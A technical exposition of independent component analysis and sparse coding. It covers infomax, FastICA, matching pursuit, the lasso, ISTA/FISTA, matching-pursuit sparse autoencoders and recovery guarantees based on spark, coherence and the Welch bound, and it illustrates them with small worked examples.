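Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, studied how much dependence between sources ICA can tolerate. They require only pairwise mean independence, meaning that knowing one source does not change the expected value of any other, although it may change its spread. They proved that D is still identifiable for sufficiently general sources of this kind. If even one of these mean-independence conditions is dropped, D is generically no longer identifiable from any single higher-order cumulant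 (a statistic such as kurtosis, extended to several variables). Non-Gaussianity alone does not make sources sufficiently general. If only fourth-order statistics are available, the sources must all have different kurtoses, which the two sources with shared loudness do not. In simulations, an algorithm that imposed only mean independence recovered mean-independent sources more stably, while enforcing full independence could harm the estimate.

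### Infomax

Bell and Sejnowski (1995), in *An Information-Maximization Approach to Blind Separation and Blind Deconvolution*, separated mixtures of up to ten speakers with a network that maximises the entropy of its outputs. The network computes u = Wx, where W is its estimate of D⁻¹, then passes each uᵢ through an S-shaped function g with values between 0 and 1.

With one input and one output, the entropy of y = g(wx) is the average of log|dy/dx| plus a term that depends only on the input. It is largest when y is uniform between 0 and 1, which happens when the steep part of the curve lies where the inputs are most common. With several outputs the joint entropy becomes

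H(y) = H(x) + log|det W| + Σ E[log g′(uᵢ)]

Its upper limit corresponds to outputs spread evenly over a cube, and such outputs are independent.

If the sources have probability density p, the log-probability of a data point is log|det W| + Σ log p(uᵢ). When p = g′, the average of this over the data equals the output entropy above minus H(x), which does not depend on W. Maximising output entropy is therefore maximum likelihood estimation, assuming the sources have density g′.

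For the logistic function, g(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), a training step computes u and y for a data point and then changes the weights by

change in W = η(I + (1 − 2y)uᵀ)W

with learning rate η. This is the version with the "natural gradient", which multiplies the ordinary gradient by WᵀW. It avoids inverting a matrix at each step and converges several orders of magnitude faster on data that nobody has whitened.

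Training stops when the average change is zero. Since 2y − 1 = tanh(u/2), each output is then uncorrelated with a squashed copy of every other output. The average of uᵢtanh(uᵢ/2) must also equal 1, which sets the scale of each output. Hérault and Jutten's rule aims at the same kind of nonlinear decorrelation.

The slope of the logistic function is peaked with exponential tails, so this version assumes sources with positive kurtosis. According to Hyvärinen and Oja, the assumed density need not be accurate as long as it is super-Gaussian or sub-Gaussian when the source is, but a mismatch makes the estimate completely wrong. *Independent Component Analysis for Mixed Sub-Gaussian and Super-Gaussian Sources* (1997) extended the approach to mixtures of both kinds of source.

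### FastICA

FastICA, which Hyvärinen and Oja introduced in 1997, looks for one source at a time and has no learning rate. It works on centred, whitened data:

1. Choose a random weight vector w of length 1.
2. Replace w by E[x̃ g(w·x̃)] − E[g′(w·x̃)]w, with averages over the data.
3. Divide w by its length.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the direction of w stops changing, apart from its sign.
5. For each further source, start again, but after every update subtract the part of w that lies along the vectors already found.

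Here g is the slope of the function that measures non-Gaussianity. For kurtosis, g(u) = u³ and the update becomes E[x̃(w·x̃)³] − 3w.

The example with two sources shows why this is fast. In terms of the true sources, w has coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). For independent sources, the update replaces each coordinate with its cube times the kurtosis of that source, so when the kurtoses are equal, tan θ becomes tan³θ. If w starts 30 degrees from a true axis, it moves to 10.9 degrees, then 0.41, then about 0.00002. At exactly 45 degrees, w would never move, but the slightest deviation grows. With a finite sample, the averages contain errors, so w settles near the true axis instead of on it.

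Kurtosis is sensitive to outliers, so Hyvärinen and Oja recommend functions that grow more slowly. One is log cosh(u), a smoothed version of the absolute value. Another is −exp(−u²/2), which, apart from its scale, is one of the three penalties Olshausen and Field had used on photographs.

### Independent components of photographs

Olshausen and Field had obtained edges by optimizing for sparse codes, but Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, optimized for independence instead. They whitened 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes, then trained W with the infomax rule for 30 passes through the data.

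ICA gives two patterns for each source. A row of W is a filter, the pixel weights that compute the source's coefficient, and the matching column of W⁻¹ is an atom, the pattern added to the image in proportion to that coefficient. Most of the 144 filters were small and oriented, and some were checkerboards. The atoms looked like edges running across much of the patch and were less localised than Olshausen and Field's. But when Bell and Sejnowski ran infomax on Olshausen's prefiltered images, the atoms were localised and came at several scales, so part of the difference was due to preprocessing.

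The mean kurtosis of the filter outputs was 10.04 for ICA, compared with 3.74 for PCA and 4.5 for the symmetric whitening filters. All three sets of filters decorrelate the pixels, so ICA's higher kurtosis reflects higher-order structure. The outputs are weighted sums of the pixels, so no sparsity penalty inflates these figures. PCA filters are not tuned to edges, but their outputs still have a kurtosis of 3.74. Differences in contrast between patches may explain much of that baseline, because a scale factor shared by all the pixels in a patch makes the outputs look sparse in every direction.

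Bell and Sejnowski took their result as support for Barlow's idea that cells in visual cortex reduce redundancy. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, questioned that interpretation by comparing ICA with PCA. PCA also reduces redundancy but doesn't produce oriented filters, so redundancy reduction can explain the orientation only if oriented filters remove much more redundancy than decorrelation alone. Higher kurtosis doesn't show that they do, because kurtosis doesn't measure redundancy.

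In 1998, van Hateren and van der Schaaf made the comparison with cells quantitative in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*. They ran FastICA on patches of 18 × 18 pixels from a collection of 4,212 calibrated photographs, typically using 120,000 patches at a time. They compared the filters, not the atoms, with published measurements of simple cells in macaques, because physiologists measure a linear cell's filter. The table gives the result of a statistical test on each distribution, where a small p-value indicates that the filters and cells differ.

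| Property | p-value |
|---|---|
| Spatial frequency bandwidth | above 0.26 |
| Orientation bandwidth | above 0.18 |
| Length of receptive field | above 0.68 |
| Ratio of length to width | above 0.47 |
| Preferred spatial frequency | below 0.001 |

The first four rows show no significant mismatch, but the test was lenient. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf counted the large variation between sets of photographs as uncertainty in the prediction, and they stretched the scale of the predicted lengths to fit the measured ones. Ringach's later cell-by-cell comparison found whole classes of cells with no matching filter. The last row is a clear failure, because nearly all the filters were tuned to frequencies close to the highest that the pixel grid allows, whereas cells cover a wide range. A preliminary analysis of video produced many low-frequency filters, mostly tuned to fast motion, which suggested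 that using still images was part of the problem.

The filters also differed visibly between photographs of a grassy waterside and photographs taken inside a wood. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf concluded that representing a large collection of images requires more components than a patch has dimensions, which is more than ordinary ICA can produce.

### Where the two methods coincide

Under three conditions ICA and sparse coding are the same model: the dictionary is complete (as many linearly independent atoms as dimensions), there is no noise, and the prior on the coefficients is sparse. Only one code then fits each data point, a = D⁻¹x, and the log-probability of the point is

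log p(x) = Σ log p(aᵢ) − log|det D|

This is the infomax objective with W = D⁻¹. For the logistic function, −log g′(u) is 2 log cosh(u/2) plus a constant. It behaves like |u| for large coefficients and like u² for small ones, so infomax on photographs is sparse coding with an L1 penalty rounded near zero.

The usual sparse coding objective caps the length of the atoms instead of including a determinant. Both the cap and the determinant keep the atoms from growing, but the determinant also depends on the angles between them. If the data are white and the atoms must be orthogonal, the determinant is constant, so the two objectives agree exactly.

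### Where they part

Sources can be independent without being sparse. Suppose two sources are whitened and an algorithm can choose only the rotation. The table gives the average L1 norm of the code at the true axes and at 45 degrees from them.

| Distribution of each source | L1 norm at the true axes | L1 norm at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| Gaussian | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Uniform | 1.73 | 1.63 |
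| Coin flip (+1 or −1) | 2 | 1.41 |

Minimising the L1 norm recovers the Laplace sources. For uniform sources and coin flips, it selects the equal mixture, which is the worst possible answer for source separation. The coin flips produce Hyvärinen and Oja's four-point example, rotated by 45 degrees and enlarged. Along one pair of axes, every point has exactly one nonzero coefficient and the coefficients are dependent, while along the other pair the coefficients are independent and always nonzero. ICA selects the independent description and sparse coding selects the sparse one, and the data alone do not make either wrong.

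The methods differ more sharply when the dictionary is overcomplete. With more atoms than dimensions, D has no inverse, so no matrix W can return the sources. Wang and Seigal point out that the data may still determine the mixing matrix, even though the individual sources can't be recovered. Sparse coding chooses a sparse code for each data point from the many possible codes. Independence alone doesn't determine which code to choose for a given point, because it describes the distribution of the sources over many points.

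Complete ICA and sparse coding also handle noise differently. Complete ICA reproduces each data point exactly, including its noise, so every coefficient carries some of that noise and almost none is exactly zero. Sparse coding has an error term, so it can leave part of a patch unexplained. Bell and Sejnowski defended the noiseless model by arguing that the statistics of an image can't identify a signal as noise. A model that treats weak signals as noise would discard the many weak high-frequency components in sharp edges. They also noted that Olshausen and Field's method can ignore low-variance directions altogether and doesn't force the coefficients to be independent or even uncorrelated.

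### Nonlinear mixtures

Comon's theorem requires the mixture to be a weighted sum. If x = f(a), where f may be any smooth invertible function, independence no longer determines the sources, even when none of them is Gaussian.

A short construction shows why. For two recordings x₁ and x₂, let u₁ be the fraction of all data points with a smaller value of x₁. Let u₂ be the fraction with a smaller value of x₂ among the points that share the same x₁. Whatever the original mixture was, u₁ and u₂ are both uniform between 0 and 1, and they are independent because u₂ has the same distribution for every value of x₁. Yet u₁ is a relabelling of the first recording, which may contain both voices. Exchanging the recordings, or rotating them first, gives other independent pairs, so independence alone does not identify the true pair.

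Identifiability therefore needs an additional assumption about either the mixing function or the sources. Much of the work on sources uses auxiliary information, an observed variable such as the time segment or class label of each data point. For example, suppose a recording is a linear mixture of two Gaussian sources, with variances 1.5 and 0.5 in one half and 0.5 and 1.5 in the other. Neither half alone would be enough to identify the sources. But if the whole recording is whitened, the first half varies most along one source and least along the other, so its principal components are the source directions.

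The nonlinear theorems generalise this idea. They require the sources to be independent given the auxiliary variable, and their distributions to change in sufficiently varied ways as that variable changes. In a standard version with n sources, the variable must take at least 2n + 1 values whose effects on the sources are not redundant. The model can then recover each source up to an invertible function of that source, which is weaker than recovering the sources up to order, sign and scale, as in the linear case. Because the sources are unobserved, researchers usually have to assume these conditions and cannot check them directly.

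## Sparse inference with a fixed dictionary

An overcomplete dictionary has no inverse, so an algorithm has to search for the code of each data point even when every atom is known. In its strictest form, the task is to

minimise ‖a‖₀ subject to ‖x − Da‖ ≤ ε

Sparse inference means approximating a signal x with as few atoms as possible while keeping the error within a tolerance ε. This is easy when the atoms are orthonormal, because we can compute the inner product of x with every atom and keep those with the largest inner products in magnitude until the error is small enough. When atoms overlap, the usefulness of one atom depends on which others are in use, and checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. There are about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose 10 atoms from 256, so checking them all at a million per second would take almost 9,000 years.

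Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994) state in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions* that finding the optimal expansion in a redundant dictionary is NP-hard. One proof converts a puzzle about teams into sparse inference. Given 3n people and a list of permitted teams of three, the puzzle is to decide whether n of the teams include everyone exactly once, which is an NP-complete problem. Each team becomes an atom with equal positive entries for its three members and zeros elsewhere, and x contains a 1 for every person. Each atom covers three entries, so an exact code needs at least n atoms, and a code with exactly n exists only if n teams cover everyone without overlapping. A fast algorithm for every sparse inference problem would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. This is a worst-case result, and inference is much easier with some dictionaries than with others.

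The three atoms in the plane, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), are enough to compare the main algorithms. Suppose the data point is x = (1, 1), produced as d₁ + d₂. No atom points in the direction of x, so every exact code needs at least two atoms, and three codes use exactly two.

| Code (a₁, a₂, a₃) | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0), which generated x | 2 | 2 |
| (0.25, 0, 1.25) | 2 | 1.5 |
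| (0, −0.33, 1.67) | 2 | 2 |

The L0 norm can't distinguish between them.

### Matching pursuit

Mallat and Zhang (1993), in *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries*, introduced a greedy method that selects one atom at a time. For atoms of length 1, it works as follows:

1. Set all coefficients to zero and the residual r to x.
2. Compute the inner product of r with every atom, and select the atom with the largest absolute value.
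3. Add that inner product to the atom's coefficient, and subtract the same multiple of the atom from r.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until r is small enough or the code has as many atoms as allowed.

For x = (1, 1) the inner products are 1, 1 and 1.4, so matching pursuit selects d₃ with coefficient 1.4, leaving the residual (0.16, −0.12). It then selects d₁ with coefficient 0.16 and d₂ with −0.12, which brings the residual to zero. The resulting code, (0.16, −0.12, 1.4), uses all three atoms, one with a negative coefficient, although two would have been enough.

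After each step, the residual is orthogonal to the atom just selected, so its squared length falls by the square of the new inner product. The error therefore never increases, but it can take infinitely many steps to reach zero. Here x has squared length 2, and the first step removes 1.96. If the dictionary contained only d₁ and d₃, matching pursuit would alternate between them forever, because each correction along one atom would disturb the fit along the other. The length of the residual would be multiplied by 0.6 at each step, going from 0.2 to 0.12 to 0.072.

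### Orthogonal matching pursuit

In *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993) used a similar pair of vectors to show this weakness. Their algorithm selects atoms the same way, but after each selection it refits the coefficients of all the selected atoms by least squares. The residual is then orthogonal to every selected atom, so the algorithm never selects the same atom twice. With a finite dictionary, it finishes in at most as many steps as there are atoms.

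In the example, it also selects d₃ and then d₁. The refit solves a₁ + 0.6a₃ = 1 and 0.8a₃ = 1, which gives the exact code (0.25, 0, 1.25) after two steps. The refit finds the best coefficients for the selected atoms, but those atoms may not be the best ones to select. After selecting d₃, the algorithm cannot discard it and switch to d₁ + d₂.

Pati and colleagues compared matching pursuit with orthogonal matching pursuit on a dictionary of 351 wavelets. On one signal, the orthogonal version took far fewer steps, but each step required more computation, and it needed 3 to 8 times as much computation overall as plain matching pursuit to reach a given error. On another signal, which combined three wavelets from the dictionary, the orthogonal version finished in three steps, and plain matching pursuit needed about 20 times as much computation. They conjectured that the orthogonal version needs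 less computation when the dictionary is very redundant, but gave no proof.

### Basis pursuit and the lasso

Greedy methods keep the L0 norm and give up on finding its minimum. The alternative is to replace the L0 norm with one that an algorithm can minimise exactly. Chen and Donoho, in *Basis pursuit*, choose the exact code with the smallest L1 norm:

minimise ‖a‖₁ subject to Da = x

This problem becomes a linear program when each coefficient is written as the difference of two non-negative numbers, so standard solvers can find the global minimum. Linear programs have solutions at the corners of the set of feasible points, and a corner here has at most m nonzero coefficients, where m is the dimension of the data. For two-dimensional data, such a solution would therefore use at most two atoms, even if the dictionary had thousands. Chen and Donoho list super-resolution (separating features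 that lie close together) and stability among the advantages of this approach over matching pursuit.

Every exact code in the example has the form (1 − 0.6t, 1 − 0.8t, t), where t is the coefficient of d₃. Starting from the generating code at t = 0, each unit of d₃ replaces 0.6 units of d₁ and 0.8 units of d₂, so the L1 norm falls by 0.4. The norm keeps falling until a₂ reaches zero at t = 1.25, then rises as a₂ becomes negative. The L1 norm is therefore smallest at (0.25, 0, 1.25), where it equals 1.5. Orthogonal matching pursuit found the same code.

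Overlapping atoms compete here as they do in Olshausen and Field's network. On their own, d₁ and d₂ match x equally well, but d₃ overlaps more with d₂. With a coefficient of 1.25, d₃ accounts for all of d₂'s match with x but only three-quarters of d₁'s.

Basis pursuit has found the code with the smallest L1 norm here, but that code did not generate the data. If we took the atoms to be causes, we would wrongly conclude that d₃ was present and d₂ was absent. A better algorithm would not help, because the generating code has a larger L1 norm than the returned code and the same L0 norm. For the point (3, 4), generated as 3d₁ + 4d₂, d₃ alone reproduces the point with a smaller L1 norm and a smaller L0 norm than the generating code. Sparse inference can recover the generating code only under further conditions on the dictionary and the number of active atoms.

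Basis pursuit reproduces x exactly, including any noise. The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced for regression in 1996, allows some error by minimising the squared error with a limit on the L1 norm. Replacing the limit with a penalty gives the equivalent objective ½‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁. For x = (1, 1), raising λ changes the code as follows.

| λ | Code (a₁, a₂, a₃) | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|
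| approaching 0 | (0.25, 0, 1.25) | approaching 0 |
| 0.1 | (0.19, 0, 1.19) | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.45 |
| 1 | (0, 0, 0.4) | 1.02 |
| 1.4 or more | (0, 0, 0) | 1.41 |

The penalty shrinks both coefficients as λ increases, and the coefficient of d₁ reaches zero at λ = 0.4. At that point d₃ has a coefficient of 1, whereas a least-squares fit using d₃ alone would give 1.4.

### Soft thresholding

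A single coefficient is enough to show that the L1 penalty, which sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, also shrinks the ones that remain. With b again standing for the value that fits the data best, the problem is to minimise

½(b − a)² + λ|a|

For positive a, the slope of this function is a − b + λ, which is zero at a = b − λ. That solution is positive only if b > λ. For negative a, the slope is a − b − λ, which gives a = b + λ, and this is negative only if b < −λ. If b lies between −λ and λ, the function rises on both sides of zero, so the minimum is at a = 0. The three cases together define the soft-thresholding function:

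S_λ(b) = sign(b) · max(|b| − λ, 0)

With λ = 0.5, soft thresholding turns 0.4 into 0, 0.6 into 0.1 and 3 into 2.5. The penalty grows at the same rate λ however large the coefficient is, so a coefficient that remains nonzero ends up λ closer to zero than the value that fits best.

Penalising the number of nonzero coefficients instead gives hard thresholding. The objective is ½b² if a = 0 and λ if a = b, so the best choice is a = b when |b| > √(2λ) and a = 0 otherwise. This avoids shrinkage, but a jumps when |b| crosses the threshold. With λ = 0.5 the threshold is 1, so b = 0.99 gives a = 0, while b = 1.01 gives a = 1.01.

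Penalties that raise |a| to a power below 1 favour sparsity more strongly than the L1 penalty. Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol (2004), in *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint*, do not use them because they would make the objective non-convex.

Shrinkage biases strong coefficients as well as weak ones. A common remedy is to use the lasso only to select atoms and then refit their coefficients by least squares. In the example, this restores (0.25, 0, 1.25) at λ = 0.1. Refitting corrects the sizes of the coefficients but does not replace wrongly selected atoms.

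### ISTA and FISTA

With orthonormal atoms, the lasso separates into one problem per coefficient, and a single round of soft thresholding solves it. Overlapping atoms couple the coefficients. The iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) deals with the coupling by repeating the update

a ← S_{λ/L}(a + (1/L)Dᵀ(x − Da))

The term inside the brackets is a gradient descent step on the squared error, and the threshold then applies the penalty. The constant L must be at least the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. At each step the algorithm replaces the squared error with a simpler function that has curvature L in every direction, equals the error at the current code and is never below it. This function does not couple the coefficients, so soft thresholding exactly minimises its sum with the penalty, and the true objective cannot increase. Daubechies and colleagues proved that their version of the iteration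 converges for penalties |a|ᵖ with p between 1 and 2. They write the error without the factor ½, so their threshold is half the penalty weight.

In the example, L = 2. With λ = 0.1 and all coefficients starting at zero, the first update gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.65) and the second gives (0.48, 0.415, 0.66). After two steps the reconstruction is close to x, but the code is far from sparse. Moving weight from d₁ and d₂ to d₃ hardly changes the reconstruction, so only the small penalty drives this change. It lowers a₂ by about 0.008 per step, and a₂ reaches zero at step 51. ISTA is slow when atoms overlap heavily because many different codes then give nearly the same reconstruction.

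Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published the accelerated version, FISTA, in 2009. It applies the same update, but at a point extrapolated from the last two codes:

y = aₖ + ((tₖ − 1)/tₖ₊₁)(aₖ − aₖ₋₁)

where t₁ = 1 and tₖ₊₁ = (1 + √(1 + 4tₖ²))/2. The factor in front of the last difference grows from 0 towards 1, so steady movement in one direction builds up speed. The guaranteed bound on the gap between the current objective and its minimum falls in proportion to 1/k² after k steps, compared with 1/k for ISTA. Reducing that bound by a factor of 100 takes about 10 times as many steps with FISTA and 100 times as many with ISTA.

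In the example, FISTA brings a₂ to zero at step 18, compared with step 51 for ISTA. The momentum then carries the other two coefficients past their final values, and later steps correct them. The objective can rise temporarily as a result, unlike with ISTA. The extrapolation adds almost no computation to each step, and both algorithms converge to the same lasso solution, with the same shrinkage.

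### The locally competitive algorithm

Christopher Rozell and colleagues designed the locally competitive algorithm in 2008 as a sparse inference method that a network of neurons or an analogue circuit could run. Each atom has a unit with an internal state uᵢ and an output aᵢ, which follow

duᵢ/dt = bᵢ − uᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼaⱼ

aᵢ = S_λ(uᵢ)

As in Olshausen and Field's network, bᵢ is the inner product of atom i with the input, and Cᵢⱼ is the overlap between atoms i and j. Here, however, a unit's output stays at exactly zero until its internal state crosses the threshold, so inactive units do not inhibit others. Units with orthogonal atoms never affect each other.

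For x = (1, 1) and λ = 0.1, the internal states settle at about 0.29, 0.05 and 1.29. The state of d₂ is below the threshold, so the output is (0.19, 0, 1.19), which is also the lasso solution. The match is exact in general because the network settles only where a = S_λ(a + Dᵀ(x − Da)), a condition that lasso solutions also satisfy.

Replacing the soft threshold with a hard one removes the shrinkage, but the resting state then depends on where the network starts. In the example, a hard threshold of 0.2 gives at least three resting states: (1, 1, 0), (0.25, 0, 1.25) and (0, 0, 1.4). One of them is the generating code, but the dynamics do not distinguish it from the other two.

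Rozell and colleagues reported that their network's codes were about as sparse as those of standard algorithms. On video, its coefficients also changed more smoothly from frame to frame than those of greedy methods. The network can start each frame from its previous state. A greedy method starts over on each frame, and a small change in the image can alter its first selection and every later one.

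### Cost and typical failures

The basic operation in sparse inference is comparing a vector with every atom. For a typical image dictionary of 256 atoms in 100 dimensions, this takes 25,600 multiplications. Matching pursuit makes one such comparison per step, so 10 steps take 256,000 multiplications. ISTA needs about twice as many per step because it also computes Da, so 100 steps take about 5 million. Greedy methods such as matching pursuit are therefore attractive when codes are very sparse. Matching pursuit can also store the overlaps between atoms in advance and use them to update its inner products after each selection instead of recomputing them. For large dictionaries, *Fast Sublinear Sparse Representation using Shallow Tree Matching Pursuit* (2014) proposes grouping similar atoms into a balanced hierarchy and searching only part of it, which is faster but somewhat less accurate.

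| Method | Code for x = (1, 1) | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | (0.16, −0.12, 1.4) | Repeated small corrections, extra atoms |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | (0.25, 0, 1.25) | An early wrong choice stays in the set |
| Basis pursuit | (0.25, 0, 1.25) | Noise enters the code |
| ISTA, λ = 0.1 | (0.19, 0, 1.19) | Shrinkage, slow progress when atoms overlap |
| FISTA, λ = 0.1 | (0.19, 0, 1.19) | Shrinkage, overshooting |
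| Locally competitive, soft threshold 0.1 | (0.19, 0, 1.19) | Shrinkage, slow settling on a digital computer |

Greedy selection can also fail where L1 minimisation succeeds. In three dimensions, let d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53) and x = d₁ + d₂. The inner products of x with the atoms are 1, 1 and 1.2, so orthogonal matching pursuit again starts with d₃. If it is limited to two atoms, it misses 22% of the squared length of x, even though d₁ and d₂ reproduce x exactly. A third step would make the fit exact and give d₃ a coefficient of zero. Basis pursuit returns d₁ + d₂ because the three atoms are now linearly independent, so no other exact code exists.

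### Matching pursuit inside an autoencoder

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) built matching pursuit into a sparse autoencoder, a network that encodes its input into a sparse hidden layer and reconstructs the input from that layer. A standard sparse autoencoder computes its code in one pass by taking weighted sums of the input and setting most of the results to zero. Their MP-SAE instead runs a sequence of matching pursuit steps with the atoms it is learning. Training adjusts the atoms to reduce the reconstruction error at the end of the sequence.

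In the three-atom example, the inner products of x with d₁ and d₂ are both 1, so an encoder that only compares the input with each atom and applies a common threshold cannot keep one and drop the other. The extra steps make the two atoms easy to tell apart, because after d₃ is subtracted, their inner products with the residual are 0.16 and −0.12. Each step is linear in the residual, but the residual depends on earlier selections, so the code as a whole is a nonlinear function of the input. Costa and colleagues argue that this makes it possible to extract features that no single linear map can.

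They were particularly interested in hierarchies, such as a general concept with several more specific ones beneath it. They assumed what they call conditional orthogonality, meaning that atoms at different levels are orthogonal while atoms at the same level may overlap. Matching pursuit suits this structure because each residual is orthogonal to the atom just selected. The residual is not guaranteed to be orthogonal to atoms selected earlier, but in the experiments it was often nearly orthogonal to those too.

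The first test used artificial data with a known dictionary of 20 atoms in 20 dimensions. Eleven were parents, and three of the parents had three children each. A child could be active only when its parent was. Two standard designs showed feature absorption, in which a learned child atom also contains the direction of its parent. This merger makes the code sparser. If parent and child are orthogonal and each has a coefficient of 1, one atom along their sum can replace both with a coefficient of 1.41. A third design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested parts of the code to reconstruct the input by themselves, sometimes avoided absorption but distorted the overlaps between siblings.

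MP-SAE recovered the dictionary perfectly when the correlation between atoms at the same level was 0 or 0.3. At 0.6 recovery was partial, and at 0.9 all the designs did poorly. The comparison was not entirely even, because the other designs had to match an average of 1.36 active atoms, while MP-SAE continued until its residual was small or its set of atoms stopped changing. Its training therefore did less to encourage merging parents with children, which may account for part of its advantage. The test dictionary was also not overcomplete, so the test lacked the ambiguity that makes inference hard in the plane.

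With 25 times as many atoms as dimensions, MP-SAE explained more of the variance in activations from four pretrained vision models than the other designs did at comparable sparsity. Its codes are therefore more efficient, but an efficient code can still use the wrong atoms, as (0.25, 0, 1.25) does.

The learned dictionaries also differed in how much their atoms overlapped. Costa and colleagues measured this with the Babel function, the largest total of absolute inner products between one atom and a given number of others. For the three atoms in the plane, the largest total with two others is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, reached at d₃. MP-SAE's dictionaries had more overlap overall than those of the standard designs, but the atoms it used together for a given input overlapped less. An encoder that subtracts what it has already reconstructed can keep similar atoms in the dictionary without using them together.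 Preliminary tests on a small language model trained on children's stories showed the same pattern.

A further experiment varied the number of active atoms after training. Autoencoders trained to use a fixed number often reconstructed their inputs worse when allowed more, while MP-SAE's reconstructions kept improving. This improvement is useful in practice, but it is little evidence of the quality of the learned atoms, because the energy equation implies it for matching pursuit steps with any dictionary.

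Costa and colleagues also trained autoencoders on embeddings from CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into the same space. Most atoms in the standard designs responded almost only to images or almost only to text, whereas many MP-SAE atoms responded to both. The researchers hypothesize that the MP-SAE's early steps remove what is specific to images or text, leaving shared content for later steps.

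They do not claim that MP-SAE is a better autoencoder in general. Its assumption may fit poorly where concepts have no hierarchy or are heavily entangled, and its greedy selection is not guaranteed to find the best code. It also selects atoms one at a time, so a code with 100 active atoms takes at least 100 steps, while a standard encoder needs one pass.

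## Recovery guarantees when the dictionary is known

Sparse inference is NP-hard in the worst case, and the sparsest code can be the wrong one, as in the earlier example of three atoms in the plane. Neither problem arises when the atoms overlap little and the code is sparse enough. Below, the dictionary D has p atoms of length 1 in m dimensions, and x = Da holds exactly for a code a with k nonzero coefficients. A recovery guarantee requires proving that every other code for x has more than k nonzero coefficients and that a fast algorithm finds a.

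### Spark

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) credits the term to *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003). Rank is the largest number of linearly independent atoms, so a dictionary can have high rank and still have spark 2 if it contains the same atom twice.

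If an exact code uses fewer than spark/2 atoms, every other exact code uses more than spark/2. To prove this, let a and b be two different exact codes for x. Then D(a − b) = 0, so the atoms where a − b is nonzero are linearly dependent, and there are at least as many of them as the spark. Since a − b cannot have more nonzero entries than a and b combined, b must have more than spark/2 if a has fewer. Counting a code's active atoms can therefore prove that it is the sparsest, without a search through the alternatives.

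The limit of spark/2 cannot be raised. When the spark s is even, some weighted sum of s atoms, with nonzero weights, equals zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives one point with two different codes of s/2 atoms each.

Any m + 1 vectors in m dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most m + 1. Random Gaussian atoms reach this maximum with probability 1. For 4,096 such atoms in 512 dimensions, the spark is 513, and any code with up to 256 active atoms is the unique sparsest code for its signal. But computing the spark of a given dictionary means searching through subsets of atoms, which is at least as hard as sparse inference. Knowing the spark also doesn't provide a method for finding the code.

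### Coherence

The coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. It takes only a comparison of all pairs, about 8.4 million for 4,096 atoms, and it gives a lower limit on the spark. Suppose a weighted sum of s atoms is zero, and let c be the largest weight in absolute value. In the inner product of the sum with that atom, the atom itself contributes c. The other s − 1 terms have to cancel it, and each contributes at most μ|c|. Hence (s − 1)μ ≥ 1, and the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. A code is therefore the unique sparsest one if

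k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

Under the same condition, both orthogonal matching pursuit and L1 minimisation find this code. Bruckstein and colleagues give short proofs of both results.

For orthogonal matching pursuit, let a₁ be the largest coefficient in absolute value. The inner product of its atom with x is a₁ plus contributions from the other k − 1 active atoms, each at most μ|a₁| in absolute value, so its absolute value is at least |a₁|(1 − (k − 1)μ). An inactive atom's inner product with x is a sum of k such contributions, so its absolute value is at most |a₁|kμ. The algorithm therefore selects an active atom if 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which rearranges to the condition above. The residual is still a combination of the same k atoms, so the argument applies at every step, and the algorithm finishes after k correct selections.

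For L1 minimisation, write any other exact code as a + h, where Dh = 0. The inner product of Dh with atom i shows that the other entries of h must cancel hᵢ, so |hᵢ| ≤ μ(‖h‖₁ − |hᵢ|). No single entry can then hold more than a share μ/(1 + μ) of the L1 norm of h, and under the condition the k active positions together hold less than half. Adding h to a lowers the L1 norm by at most the part of h on the active positions and raises it by the part on the inactive ones. The norm therefore increases, and a has the smallest L1 norm of all exact codes. (In the plane, the positions of d₁ and d₂ hold 1.4/2.4 of h, more than half, and L1 minimisation did miss that code.)

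One pair of similar atoms can make μ large even if all the other overlaps are tiny. Tropp's *Greed is Good* gives a finer condition that also covers both algorithms. It uses cumulative coherence, also called the Babel function, which adds up an atom's largest overlaps. In the argument for orthogonal matching pursuit, the totals for k − 1 and k other atoms replace (k − 1)μ and kμ, and their sum must be below 1. Suppose each atom has an overlap of 0.4 with one partner and at most 0.01 with the rest. The coherence condition then guarantees recovery for only one active atom, while the cumulative condition guarantees it for up to 11.

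### The Welch bound

An overcomplete dictionary cannot have arbitrarily low coherence. The matrix DᵀD holds all the inner products between atoms. Its trace is p and its rank is at most m, which forces the sum of its squared entries to be at least p²/m. The diagonal accounts for p of this sum, and the remaining p(p − 1) entries must supply the rest. The largest of them is at least as large as their root mean square, so

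μ ≥ √((p − m) / (m(p − 1)))

This is the Welch bound. A dictionary attains it only if all pairs of its atoms overlap equally. The table applies the bound to several dictionary sizes.

| Dimensions | Atoms | Lowest possible μ | Largest k the condition covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1,024 | 0.031 | 16 |
| 512 | 4,096 | 0.041 | 12 |
| 512 | 65,536 | 0.044 | 11 |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 0.021 | 24 |

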